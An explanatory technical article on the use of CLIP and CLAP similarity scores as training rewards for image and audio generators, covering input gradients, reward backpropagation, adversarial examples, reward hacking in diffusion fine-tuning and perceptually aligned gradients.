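# Perceptually aligned gradients and the robustness of CLIP and CLAP as rewards for image and audio generators

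## How a similarity score becomes a training signal for a generator

CLIP and CLAP are neural networks that score how well a text describes an image or a sound. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), from OpenAI, handles images, and CLAP (Contrastive Language-Audio Pretraining), from a group at Microsoft, handles audio. Their makers built them for recognition tasks, such as naming the object in a photograph. But an image generator can also learn to make pictures that score higher for a given caption, and people who build generators now use such scores as rewards.

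The score is a differentiable function of the pixels, so for any image we can compute the direction of small change that raises the score fastest. This direction is the score's *input gradient*. Following it raises the score, but often the image looks no more like the text to a person than it did before. In some networks, chiefly those whose training included deliberately disturbed inputs, the input gradient traces shapes and textures that people recognise as belonging to the text. Researchers call these *perceptually aligned gradients*, and *CLIPAG* (Ganz and Elad, 2023) reported them in a version of CLIP retrained in this way. Whether such a scorer also makes a better reward depends partly on whether and how its gradient reaches the generator.

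### Two encoders and a cosine

An *encoder* is a network that turns its input into a vector of fixed dimension, the input's *embedding*. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and their embeddings have the same dimension, so an image can be compared with a text. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if the embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, whatever their magnitudes.

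To train it, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, gathered 400 million images from the internet together with the text that accompanied them. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs and computes all $N \times N$ cosines. Write $c_{ij}$ for the cosine between image $i$ and text $j$, and $\tau$ for a scale factor that the model learns along the way. The loss is

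$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{\tau c_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{\tau c_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{\tau c_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{\tau c_{ji}}}\right).$$

The left-hand term is small when each image is more similar to its own text than to the other texts in the batch, and the right-hand term is small when each text is more similar to its own image than to the other images. These comparisons are why the loss is called "contrastive". Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each training step compared 32,768 true pairings with roughly a billion false ones.

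The loss depends only on how a pair's cosine compares with the others in its batch, so the raw value has no fixed meaning. In practice it is low. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports average CLIP scores between 0.20 and 0.28 for the output of six text-to-image models, which correspond to angles of 74 to 78 degrees if read as cosines.

Elizalde, Deshmukh and colleagues (2022), in *CLAP*, applied the same method to sound, with a far smaller dataset of 128,010 audio-text pairs. They convert each clip into a log-Mel spectrogram, a grid of the sound's energy in 64 frequency bands over time, and pass it to a convolutional network. The text goes through BERT, an existing language model, and linear projections map both outputs to 1,024 numbers. Without task-specific training, the model recognised everyday sounds well (82.6% accuracy on ESC-50, a standard test set), but its accuracy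 on spoken keywords was only 10.6%, where guessing gives 8.3%. Elizalde and colleagues attribute this to the training captions, which describe events and scenes but rarely the content of speech. Later groups have used more data, such as the web-scale corpus of *LAION-Audio-XL* (2026).

The *embedding-similarity reward* is the cosine between the CLIP or CLAP embeddings of the generated output and the prompt. Several other popular rewards also use CLIP. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) describe two in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*. The LAION aesthetic predictor is a small network on top of CLIP embeddings, fitted to 176,000 human ratings, and Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2) is a CLIP model fine-tuned on 798,090 human choices between images. The gradients of both pass through a CLIP image encoder.

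### The input gradient

Let $x$ be the generated output as one long list of pixel values or audio samples, $f$ the encoder, $u = f(x)$ the output's embedding, and $v$ the prompt's embedding scaled to length 1. The reward is

$$s(x) = \cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|}.$$

Differentiating with respect to $u$ by the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial u} = \frac{v}{\|u\|} - \frac{(u\cdot v)\,u}{\|u\|^3} = \frac{1}{\|u\|}\left(v - \cos(u,v)\,\frac{u}{\|u\|}\right).$$

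The step back to pixels needs the encoder's Jacobian $J_f$, a table with one column per pixel value and one row per coordinate of the embedding, whose entries record how fast each coordinate moves when that pixel value changes. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x s = J_f(x)^\top \, \frac{1}{\|u\|}\left(v - \cos(u,v)\,\frac{u}{\|u\|}\right).$$

The bracket is the text embedding minus its component along $u$. This remainder is perpendicular to $u$ because the cosine changes only when $u$ turns, not when it lengthens. The remainder has length $\sqrt{1-s^2}$, which is 0.96 at a cosine of 0.27, so at typical scores nearly all of the text embedding contributes to the gradient. Dividing by $\|u\|$ is needed because a given displacement turns a long vector less than a short one, and it affects only the size of the gradient.

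The transposed Jacobian then converts the desired change in the embedding into a gradient over pixel values. Each value's entry in the gradient is the dot product of its Jacobian column with the desired direction, so the entry is large if a small change to that value moves the embedding a lot towards the text.

This last factor alone determines what the change will look like. Two encoders could assign an image the same embedding, and hence the same score and bracket, but have quite different Jacobians. An encoder can therefore score ordinary images accurately but give useless directions for changing them.

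For sound, the encoder takes a spectrogram as input, so the gradient must also pass back through the spectrogram computation to reach the audio samples. Elizalde and colleagues use a spectrogram that covers 50 to 8,000 Hz, so anything a generator produces above 8,000 Hz gets practically no gradient, although much of it is audible.

### Pixels, guidance and weights

The simplest way to use the gradient is to optimise the output directly, by starting from some image, adding a small multiple of $\nabla_x s$, and repeating. At CLIP's common input size of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, this means optimising 150,528 numbers that can each change independently. Images made this way often "fulfill the numerical objective but are unrecognizable to humans", according to a passage Ganz and Elad quote from the paper on CLIPDraw, a program that makes drawings by adjusting curves to raise a CLIP score.

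*Guidance* brings in a generator but leaves its weights alone. The generators in question are mostly diffusion models, which start from pure noise and remove it over some tens or hundreds of steps. At each step the model proposes a Gaussian distribution, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, for the slightly cleaner image that comes next. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, worked out how to steer this towards a class $y$. Multiply the proposal by a classifier's probability $p(y \mid x_t)$, approximate the logarithm of that probability by a straight line around $\mu$, and complete the square. The result is the same Gaussian with a shifted mean:

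$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu + w\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y\mid x_t),\ \Sigma\big),$$

where $w$ is a dial for the strength of the push. *GLIDE* (2021), on a text-guided diffusion model, puts the dot product of CLIP's image and caption embeddings in place of the log-probability.

However, $x_t$ is still full of noise, and the public CLIP models were not trained on noisy images. *GLIDE* deals with this by training a CLIP on noised images. The other usual remedy, described in *Composite Diffusion* (2023), is to estimate the finished image from $x_t$ and score the estimate. Early in sampling these estimates are blurry, and *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) points out that blurry images also fall outside the training data of off-the-shelf scorers.

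*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) says that classifier guidance can be interpreted as an attempt to fool the classifier with a gradient-based attack. Dhariwal and Nichol, however, reported that they could raise the gradient scale by an order of magnitude without getting adversarial images. This may well be partly because they trained their classifier on noisy inputs.

*Reward backpropagation* permanently changes the generator. The generator produces an image, the reward model scores it, and the gradient passes back through the image and the sampling steps to the generator's weights. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that a naive implementation would need about a terabyte of memory for Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator. Their method, AlignProp, needs about 15 gigabytes. It trains 800,000 parameters in small added matrices (low-rank adapters, or LoRA) while the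 800 million original weights stay frozen, and it recomputes intermediate results during the backward pass instead of storing them.

The main methods differ in how far back the gradient travels:

- ReFL, from Xu and colleagues, samples as usual to a randomly chosen late step, between the 30th and 40th of 40, then jumps straight to a predicted finished image, scores that, and updates the weights through this one step. They chose late steps because scores before the 30th did not yet tell good images from bad.
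- DRaFT, from Clark and colleagues, scores the actual final image and sends the gradient through all 50 steps. A variant, DRaFT-K, stops after the last $K$. Another, DRaFT-LV, uses only the last step but repeats it with fresh noise and adds up the gradients, which makes the estimate less erratic.
- AlignProp also scores the final image and draws the number of steps at random, anywhere from 0 to 50, for each update. With the full chain every time, the model collapsed to a single image within two epochs.

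The three papers disagree on the best number of steps. Xu and colleagues found training on the last step alone unstable. Clark and colleagues found that it gave the best results for the compute used, and that results got worse beyond ten steps as the gradients exploded. Prabhudesai and colleagues got an average HPSv2 reward of 2.91 with one step, 3.14 with ten and 3.30 with a random number of steps. Differences in set-up may explain the disagreement, since even the last two papers used different versions of Stable Diffusion. The disagreement matters little here because the chain begins with the reward's gradient with respect to the image, whatever the number of steps.

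### What the generator lets through

Write the generator as $x = G_\theta(z, c)$, with weights $\theta$, starting noise $z$ and prompt $c$, and let $g = \nabla_x r$ be the reward's input gradient. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta r = J_G^\top g,$$

where $J_G$ records how each pixel responds to each weight. A small training step of size $\eta$ moves the weights by $\eta J_G^\top g$, and this in turn moves the image by approximately

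$$\Delta x \approx \eta\, J_G J_G^\top g.$$

Direct optimisation would have moved the image by $\eta g$. Here, the matrix $J_G J_G^\top$ filters $g$ first. It sets to zero any part of $g$ that no small change of the weights can produce, while patterns that the weights produce easily come through strongly.

Averaging filters the gradient further. The generator uses the same weights for every prompt and noise sample, and each update averages $J_G^\top g$ over a batch. Patterns that raise the score of many images therefore add up, while those that raise the score of only one image tend to cancel out.

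An experiment by Clark and colleagues shows the filter's effect. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion using prompts for mice, dogs and bears. The reward was the confidence of ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier, that the picture showed a cat. Someone editing pixels directly could have raised that confidence with noise too faint to see. The fine-tuned generator instead produced animals with nearly the right shape but cat-like texture. The exploit was now visible and, in a sense, meaningful, but it was still an exploit because the prompts asked for other animals.

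Reward backpropagation can improve a generator's images even when the encoder lacks recognisable input gradients. Prabhudesai and colleagues used AlignProp to train Stable Diffusion on HPSv2, whose CLIP encoder had no adversarial training that they mention. Crowd workers who compared the results with those of the original Stable Diffusion judged AlignProp's image more consistent with the text in 65.6% of comparisons and better in quality in 79.2%. Clark and colleagues report that their model, tuned on a mix of HPSv2 and two other scores, almost always produced images that matched the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", while the original did so less than half the time.

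This protection may not last through training. The filter changes as training goes on because $J_G$ depends on the weights, and the equation for $\Delta x$ holds only for one small training step. Stopping the gradient early also doesn't confine the damage to late sampling steps, because the same adapters run at every step. Clark and colleagues found that training through the last sampling step alone altered the whole sampling chain.

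### Using the score without its gradient

A generator can also learn from the reward as a bare number. Policy-gradient reinforcement learning rests on the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\,r(x) = \mathbb{E}\big(r(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\big).$$

One way to train the generator is to sample outputs, score them, and make each more likely in proportion to its reward. The update uses $r(x)$ but no derivative of $r$, so the scorer could be a person or a program with no gradient. For diffusion models, the update adjusts the probabilities of the individual denoising steps.

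This generality slows training. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT raises the LAION aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than policy-gradient methods. Prabhudesai and colleagues reached an HPSv2 reward of 2.8 in 48 minutes on four GPUs, while DDPO, a leading policy-gradient method, took about 23 hours on the same GPUs.

Training on preference pairs uses even less of the score. The generator produces two outputs for the same prompt, the scorer picks the better one, and the generator is then trained to favour it. TangoFlux, a text-to-audio generator, uses CLAP to rank the outputs. Choosing the best of several samples is the easiest method to set up and requires no training. Xu and colleagues generate 64 images for a prompt and keep the one with the highest score.

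None of these methods uses the encoder's Jacobian, so they don't benefit directly from perceptually aligned gradients. They need the score to rank the generator's actual outputs correctly, which CLIP does not do especially well. Xu and colleagues found that CLIP agreed with human preference on 54.8% of pairs of generated images, compared with 50% for chance and 65.1% for their own model, which was trained on human comparisons. A robust encoder could still help here, but only by giving better scores.

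### Adversarial examples, robust training and reward hacking

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In the best-known case, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces, a photograph of a panda plus a layer of imperceptible noise becomes, for the classifier, a gibbon. The noise comes from the input gradient. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gives the recipe as

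$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y)\big),$$

which moves every pixel value by the same tiny amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss $\mathcal{L}$ for the true label $y$. Replace the loss with the similarity to a prompt and this is a crude version of the direct optimisation above.

The limit on the alteration is called the *perturbation radius*, and its meaning depends on the distance measure used. A radius of 8/255 in the maximum norm lets each pixel value change by up to 8 of its 255 levels. Ganz and Elad used a radius of 1.5 in the Euclidean norm, which is about one level per value when spread evenly over 150,528 pixel values.

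*Adversarial training* builds such alterations into learning. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) frames it as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

For each training image, the inner problem is to find the change within the radius that most increases the current network's error, for example by pushing it to classify a panda as a gibbon. The outer problem is to adjust the weights so that the network still classifies the altered image as a panda. In practice, the inner search is approximate and takes a few gradient steps per image.

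*Randomised smoothing* gets robustness from a network by averaging its output over random noise:

$$\hat f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{n \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\, f(x+n).$$

Suppose a score is zero along a line except for a spike of height 1 and width 0.01. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the smoothed score, which is the average over noisy copies of the input, is only about 0.04 at the spike because most copies miss it. A plateau of height 1 and width 1 keeps nearly its full height at the centre. Smoothing therefore lowers high scores that depend on an exact input and preserves those that hold across a neighbourhood. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses this effect to guarantee the robustness of classifiers. For 49% of ImageNet test photos, its smoothed classifier gave the correct label and provably kept it under any change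 of Euclidean length below 0.5.

*Reward hacking* is a rise in the reward without a rise in the quality it was meant to measure. Clark and colleagues use the term for a fine-tuned model that converged on one high-scoring image. They also describe a milder case that fits the definition, in which a model trained on preference scores filled its pictures with conspicuous detail even when the prompt called for a simple style. Adversarial changes can cause reward hacking, but a scorer that resisted all of them could still give cluttered images higher scores.

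## Adversarial changes, semantic changes and how to tell them apart

When an image's score rises, the image may look the same as before, or it may fill with visible texture that resembles nothing in particular. It may also change in a way that anyone can describe, with gaudier colours, more clutter, or the same attractive composition whatever the prompt. Most of the documented flaws in the output of hacked generators are easy to see. Discussions of reward hacking can give the opposite impression because they often start from examples like the panda that a classifier labels a gibbon after an imperceptible change to the image.

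Invisible changes and meaningless texture both count as adversarial because they change the score without changing how well a person thinks the output matches the text. Exaggeration is harder to classify because it often begins as a semantic change, even a welcome one, and becomes reward hacking when it goes too far.

Adversarial training of the encoder works directly against invisible changes and may help against meaningless texture. It offers no obvious protection when a generator overdoes something people like, such as vivid colour.

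### Invisible changes

Anyone who can edit pixels directly can produce invisible changes. In *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, Ganz and Elad (2024, revised 2025) measured how far such changes move the score. They compared ordinary CLIP with CLIP-JEM, a version they had retrained on adversarial images and on poor images made by following its own gradients. For each instruction in a benchmark for text-based photo editing, they scored the output of Imagic, a strong editing system, along with the unedited photograph and plain noise. They then altered every image by at most 2/255 per pixel value to lower the scores of the Imagic edits and raise those of the others.

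| Image | CLIP | CLIP, attacked | CLIP-JEM | CLIP-JEM, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited by Imagic | 0.3031 | 0.2053 | 0.2016 | 0.1951 |
| Unedited | 0.2740 | 0.3547 | 0.1811 | 0.1866 |
| Noise | 0.2033 | 0.3037 | 0.0905 | 0.0959 |

Both models rank the images sensibly before the attack. After it, ordinary CLIP scores unedited photographs and even noise higher than it scored the correct edits before the attack. CLIP-JEM's scores change by less than 0.01, and its ranking stays the same.

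This is a large improvement, but the attack still closed more than half of the gap between the edited and unedited images. CLIP-JEM scored the edited images 0.0205 higher before the attack and 0.0085 higher afterwards. The alterations were also about as large as those in CLIP-JEM's training. The training radius was 3.0, apparently in the Euclidean norm, and a change of 2/255 in each of 150,528 pixel values has a Euclidean length of 3.04. The paper doesn't state how many steps the attack took, so its strength is hard to judge. Reward training doesn't limit how far an image may move in this way.

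Fine-tuned generators seem to fail differently. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined rewards for aesthetics, human preference and consistency with the prompt. In every setting, the generators produced visibly unrealistic artefacts that scored highly. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) treats reward hacking as a form of adversarial attack and compares it to small perturbations that inflate a classifier's output. The comparison describes the mechanism reasonably well, since both exploit the scorer's input gradient. But it doesn't describe well how the images look, because a generator uses the same weights for every image and can't easily produce the exact pixel pattern needed to change one image invisibly.

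Some of this may be a selection effect, because researchers are more likely to publish visible failures, such as an octopus with too many arms. If a generator learned an invisible exploit, its reward would rise while its images looked the same, and its developers might conclude that training had achieved little.

### Meaningless texture

The CLIPAG paper quotes the remark about images "unrecognizable to humans" from *CLIPDraw* (Frans, Soros and Witkowski, 2021). The CLIPDraw program draws with curves and normally scores several randomly cropped and tilted copies of the drawing, so the drawing has to match the text under all of these distortions. Scoring only the drawing itself produced high-scoring images that were "nonsense when viewed by humans". Keeping the distorted copies but optimising pixels instead of curves produced interesting textures with no coherent shapes or colours.

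In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) looked for one image that would match many texts at once. Ten famous artworks, including the *Mona Lisa* and *Guernica*, had CLIP scores between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles. An image optimised from random pixels scored 0.54 or 0.55 with each of the ten titles, although people can't recognise anything in it.

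Freiberger and colleagues trace this to CLIP's *modality gap*. CLIP places image and text embeddings in separate regions, so even a photograph that matches its text well reaches a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. This leaves a wide range of higher scores that images resembling no photograph can reach. Such images can also score highly for texts they were not optimised for. Freiberger and colleagues optimised another one for 25 of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard photo collection. In the other 975 categories, it still outscored 87% of the real photographs on average.

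Freiberger and colleagues also ran a variant of the search restricted to images that Stable Diffusion's decoder, which turns the model's compressed representation into pixels, can produce. The resulting image scored 0.32 to 0.38 with the ten titles, which still equals or beats the artworks' scores. The decoder can therefore still produce fooling images, although it may make them less extreme. This search also didn't use gradients, which probably lowered the scores too. It didn't involve the denoising network, so if something in Stable Diffusion does block such images during fine-tuning, it is more likely to be that network.

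Ordinary CLIP can reward meaningless texture even when nobody has optimised the texture to raise the score. Ganz and Elad blended Imagic's images with uniform random noise. CLIP scored noisier versions above clean ones up to a blending weight of 0.45, while CLIP-JEM's score fell as the noise increased. The weight is apparently the share of noise, since the plot treats zero as the clean image, although the printed formula makes it the share of the image. A person would notice noise at these levels immediately. Ganz and Elad attribute this difference between the models to the part of CLIP-JEM's training that lowers the scores of poor images, so the result is weak evidence that adversarial training alone would help.

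Fine-tuned generators can also produce texture, even when the scorer is not a neural network. In 2023 Clark and colleagues rewarded Stable Diffusion for images that change a lot under JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. After too much training, the images had strong fine-grained texture and had lost much of their content, and one octopus had more than eight arms. This reward has no encoder to make robust, and it is higher for images with more fine detail, which the generator learned to produce.

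Clark and colleagues also briefly tried plain CLIP similarity as the reward, with the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes". The score rose, but image quality fell after many steps. They don't describe the damage in enough detail to tell whether it was texture or something more recognisable. Three years later, *PAST* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, still calls reward hacking unresolved, and lists structural distortions, lost detail and uniform patterns among the effects of relying too heavily on aesthetic or text-alignment rewards.

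### Exaggeration and collapse

Clark and colleagues trained a model on the LAION aesthetic score with 45 prompts, each naming a common animal. Its pictures improved at first, then converged on one high-scoring image, but were still perfectly recognisable.

Clark and colleagues tried to prevent this in two ways. They first switched off random units in the aesthetic predictor during training, but the collapse happened even with 95% of them off. This suggests that the favoured image doesn't depend on a few odd units in the predictor. It is weaker evidence about the underlying CLIP encoder, which they don't appear to have altered. They then added a reward for differences between images in the same batch. The images became more varied, but their aesthetic scores fell and some came out overly stylised.

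Other rewards exaggerate other features. Training on HPSv2 made pictures more colourful and less photorealistic. Clark and colleagues rewarded a generator according to an object detector's confidence that strawberries were present, and its bowls of fruit contained more and more strawberries as training went on. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes gigantic text overlays in images from generators whose reward checks for legible writing. It also describes generators collapsing onto a few high-scoring patterns, which it attributes partly to reward maximisation itself, regardless of the scorer's flaws.

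Direct optimisation can also exaggerate when its constraints rule out noise. Given the prompt "a realistic painting of a sailboat", CLIPDraw drew a sea full of sailboats. Its drawing for "Hashtag" contained the word "hashtag" many times.

### Asking a person

The most direct test is to show someone the output without the prompt and ask what it depicts. Meaningless texture fails this test immediately. For invisible changes, it is better to show people the image before and after optimisation and ask which version matches the text more closely. If the score has risen a lot and people choose at random, the change is adversarial.

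Text drawn inside an image is hard to classify as an adversarial or a semantic change. Frans and colleagues found that CLIPDraw tends to put words from the prompt into its drawings. "Yeti taking a selfie" had letters resembling "Yeti" in a corner, and "Third Eye" had similar lettering scattered all over. Someone who hadn't seen the prompt might guess it by reading the drawing. The change is literally semantic, since a person can see the connection to the prompt, but someone who asks for a yeti presumably wants a yeti and not a label. When Frans and colleagues penalised similarity to the phrase "Words and text", the "Hashtag" drawing had fewer words and gained a set of faces like those seen on social media.

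CLIPDraw's "Fast Food" is more debatable. It has hamburgers and a McDonald's logo, but also two joggers in a race. Some viewers will see the joggers as an error and others as a joke. So people have to be asked whether the picture is a better answer to the prompt, not just whether they recognise something in it, and they won't always agree.

### Asking another scorer

Human judgements are slow and expensive, so researchers often rescore the outputs with a *held-out scorer*, a model that the optimiser never used. If the gain in score came from quirks of the original scorer, it should mostly disappear under the held-out one.

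In the 2023 CLIPAG paper, Ganz and Elad applied this test to CLIPDraw. They generated drawings for 100 prompts and used two other CLIP models to match each drawing to one of the 100 prompts. For drawings made without the distorted copies, the two models chose the right prompt 2% and 1% of the time, and guessing gives 1%. For drawings made with the copies, the figures were 31% and 70%. This confirms what Frans and colleagues had reported by eye two years earlier. The result also depends heavily on which held-out scorer is used, since the 31% and the 70% are for the same drawings.

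The raw similarities were less clear. One held-out model gave the nonsense drawings an average of 27.1 (a cosine of 0.271) and the better drawings 35.4. A reader who saw only the 27.1 could easily have mistaken the nonsense for a mediocre match.

This test is much worse at catching recognisable exaggeration, especially when the scorers are related. HPSv2 and PickScore, another score trained on human preferences, both started from the same CLIP model, OpenCLIP-H. Two scorers that learned similar preferences from similar data, starting from the same weights, can easily give high scores to the same exaggeration. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on PickScore and evaluated it with HPSv2, whose average rose from 0.2695 to 0.2875. Training on HPSv2 itself raised the average to 0.3467, so the gain from PickScore was a little under a quarter as large. They describe this as transferring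 fairly well. However, they also printed unselected samples from a model trained on PickScore in the same way, and described it as overfitted, with less diversity and photorealism, even though the held-out score had risen.

Freiberger and colleagues provide mixed evidence on whether a held-out scorer catches adversarial changes. They produced fooling images for BLIP and SigLIP, two later models that match images with text, and for a CLIP model with a convolutional encoder, which seemed somewhat less vulnerable. But they optimised a new image for each model, so their results show that all these models have the weakness but don't show whether an image made for one would fool another.

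Their work on the modality gap gives a partial answer. They moved CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other by a quarter of the distance between the two averages, which had little effect on normal accuracy. Before the shift, a fooling image for 25 ImageNet categories outscored 99.92% of the real photographs in those categories. After the shift, the same image outscored 3.2%. But when they optimised a new image against the shifted model, it outscored 63.2%. So even a scorer closely related to the original can expose an adversarial image, provided the image was not optimised against that scorer. A developer who adds the held-out scorer to the reward, or repeatedly uses its scores to choose training runs, gradually makes it useless as a test.

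### Measuring the change

One can also measure the size and frequency of the change itself. Size is the largest or typical change per pixel, and frequency describes whether the change is in fine grain or broad shapes. A tiny change in fine grain is almost certainly adversarial, and a large change in broad shapes is at least likely to be visible.

The size of a change can be misleading, as another fooling image from Freiberger and colleagues shows. They started from an existing picture and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 15 of its 255 levels. The result still clearly resembled a natural image, despite some unnatural patterns, and scored 0.45 to 0.49 with all ten artwork titles. Changes of 10 levels or fewer gave poor results. In the CLIP-JEM test, 2 levels were enough to raise ordinary CLIP's score for one text by 0.08, but matching many texts at once seems to require a visible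 change. The change here was visible but not semantic, since the patterns have nothing to do with the *Mona Lisa*. Yet it altered CLIP's embedding of the picture greatly, with a cosine of only 0.29 between the embeddings of the original and altered images.

Such patterns are regular enough for an image classifier to detect. Freiberger and colleagues trained one that correctly classified 99.01% of a test set in which half the images were fooling images. But they made the training and test images by the same method, so a different optimiser might leave traces that this classifier would miss.

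Frequency is an unreliable test when fine detail carries meaning. It would group the texture on the fine-tuned model's mice, dogs and bears with meaningless grain, although anyone can see that the texture looks like cat. Measuring either size or frequency would also misclassify the aesthetic collapse as a semantic change, because it changes whole compositions.

Choosing a reference image is also a problem when measuring changes in a fine-tuned generator's output. Clark and colleagues give the models the same prompt and starting noise, which is sensible for comparing images side by side. But fine-tuning can move the animal or replace the background, and subtracting one image from the other then mostly measures those changes.

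## What perceptually aligned gradients are and how they are measured

The tests so far examine an image after optimisation. Inspecting the scorer's input gradient can reveal a problem earlier. Most research on input gradients concerns image classifiers. A classifier computes one number per class, the *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The gradient of the "dog" logit shows how to change the pixels to raise that logit, just as the gradient of CLIP's cosine with the caption "a dog" shows how to change them to raise the cosine.

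### Gradients that trace the object

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers on handwritten digits, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet photographs grouped into broad classes such as dogs, birds and fish. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and displayed it as a picture after only scaling and clipping. The pictures looked like noise for the ordinary networks, but followed the edges and other visible features of the object for the adversarially trained ones.

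They then started from a test image and took repeated gradient steps that increased the loss, up to a maximum Euclidean distance from the original. On ImageNet, the robust network had trained on changes of length up to 1, and they now allowed changes of length up to 40. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, a change of length 40 shifts each pixel value by about 26 of 255 levels, compared with less than one level in training, which is too small to see. The ordinary network's images looked like noisy copies of the original, while the robust network's could often pass for members of another class.

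Tsipras and colleagues explain this by the kind of small changes chosen for training. People ignore these changes, so a network that learns to ignore them too has to rely on features closer to those people use. Tsipras and colleagues call their experiments "only exploratory" and credit Ross and Doshi-Velez, who had already found more interpretable gradients in digit and character classifiers after penalising the size of the input gradient.

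A year later, the same group used the effect to generate images. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, fitted a Gaussian distribution to the training images of each class, drew a blurry starting image $x_0$ from it, and searched nearby for the image with the lowest loss for that class:

$$x = \underset{\|x'-x_0\|_2 \le \epsilon}{\arg\min}\ \mathcal{L}(x', y), \qquad x_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_y, \Sigma_y).$$

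The random start provides variety and the rough colours and layout typical of the class, so the image doesn't have to come entirely from the gradient. With small changes to the objective, robust classifiers also filled in missing regions, sharpened low-resolution images and turned sketches of animals into realistic pictures.

Two standard metrics gave conflicting results on ImageNet. The Inception Score, which is higher for images that another classifier labels confidently, was 259.0 for the robust classifier's images and 233.1 for those of BigGAN, then a leading generator. But the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, was 36.0 for the robust classifier and 7.4 for BigGAN (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often carry over to other classifiers and probably inflate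 the Inception Score. The optimiser had never used the Inception network, so scoring images with a held-out model may not prevent this inflation.

A classifier doesn't need to be very accurate for this to work. The one used for the ImageNet images was only 45% accurate. It doesn't need to be strongly robust either. *MAGIC* (2022) generates images with a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained at a small radius so that it keeps high accuracy. However, robustness doesn't guarantee that the gradient changes the right thing. When Santurkar and colleagues trained robust classifiers only to tell horses from zebras, some of the classifiers failed to produce meaningful translations between the two. They attribute such failures to tasks so easy that a network can rely on the background instead of the animal.

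### The same effect without adversarial training

Adversarial training uses input gradients to construct its training images, so the effect might have been a by-product of that procedure. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomised smoothing. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet images with added Gaussian noise but no adversarial examples. At each of 300 steps, they averaged the gradient of the target class's logit over 20 noisy copies of the image. The resulting images resembled the target class, as they did for an adversarially trained network, while an ordinary network again produced noise.

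The images often lacked overall coherence. A synthesised solar dish, for example, came out as several overlapping dishes. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1.0, the procedure tended to paint one instance of the target, while at 0.25 it scattered parts of the target around the picture. More robustness didn't always improve the images. Kaur and colleagues also tried a base network trained adversarially on the smoothed classifier, which had much better certified accuracy, but saw no large difference in image quality.

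The paper's experiments don't show how much of the effect comes from averaging and how much from training on noise, because all the smoothed networks had trained on noise. With a single noisy copy per step, the images were only slightly less developed (one terrier had fewer ears, for example). That could mean training matters more, although 300 steps with fresh noise also do a lot of averaging.

By 2026, other researchers were using the finding in their own methods. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) measures distances between images with frozen, adversarially trained networks, because their gradients tend to point towards changes that people can recognise.

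### Three effects under one name

Kaur and colleagues define perceptually aligned gradients by what happens when someone follows them. Others use the term for what the gradient itself looks like. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, distinguish three effects and use the name for all of them:

- **Relevant features.** A picture of the gradient highlights the parts of the image that matter for the class and ignores distractors.
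- **Generation.** Repeated steps along the gradient draw something that people recognise as the class.
- **Sharper smoothed maps.** Averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of an image, a technique called SmoothGrad, gives a visually sharper map than an ordinary network's plain gradient.

SmoothGrad can produce a sharper map from an ordinary network whose gradients aren't perceptually aligned. It doesn't change the network, so the plain gradient still looks noisy, and following it still adds noise to the input.

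A classifier can also highlight relevant features without being able to generate the right class. Let $z_c(x)$ be the logit for class $c$, and add the same function $h(x)$ to every logit. The probabilities stay the same because the extra factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_c(x)+h(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k(x)+h(x)}} = \frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}}.$$

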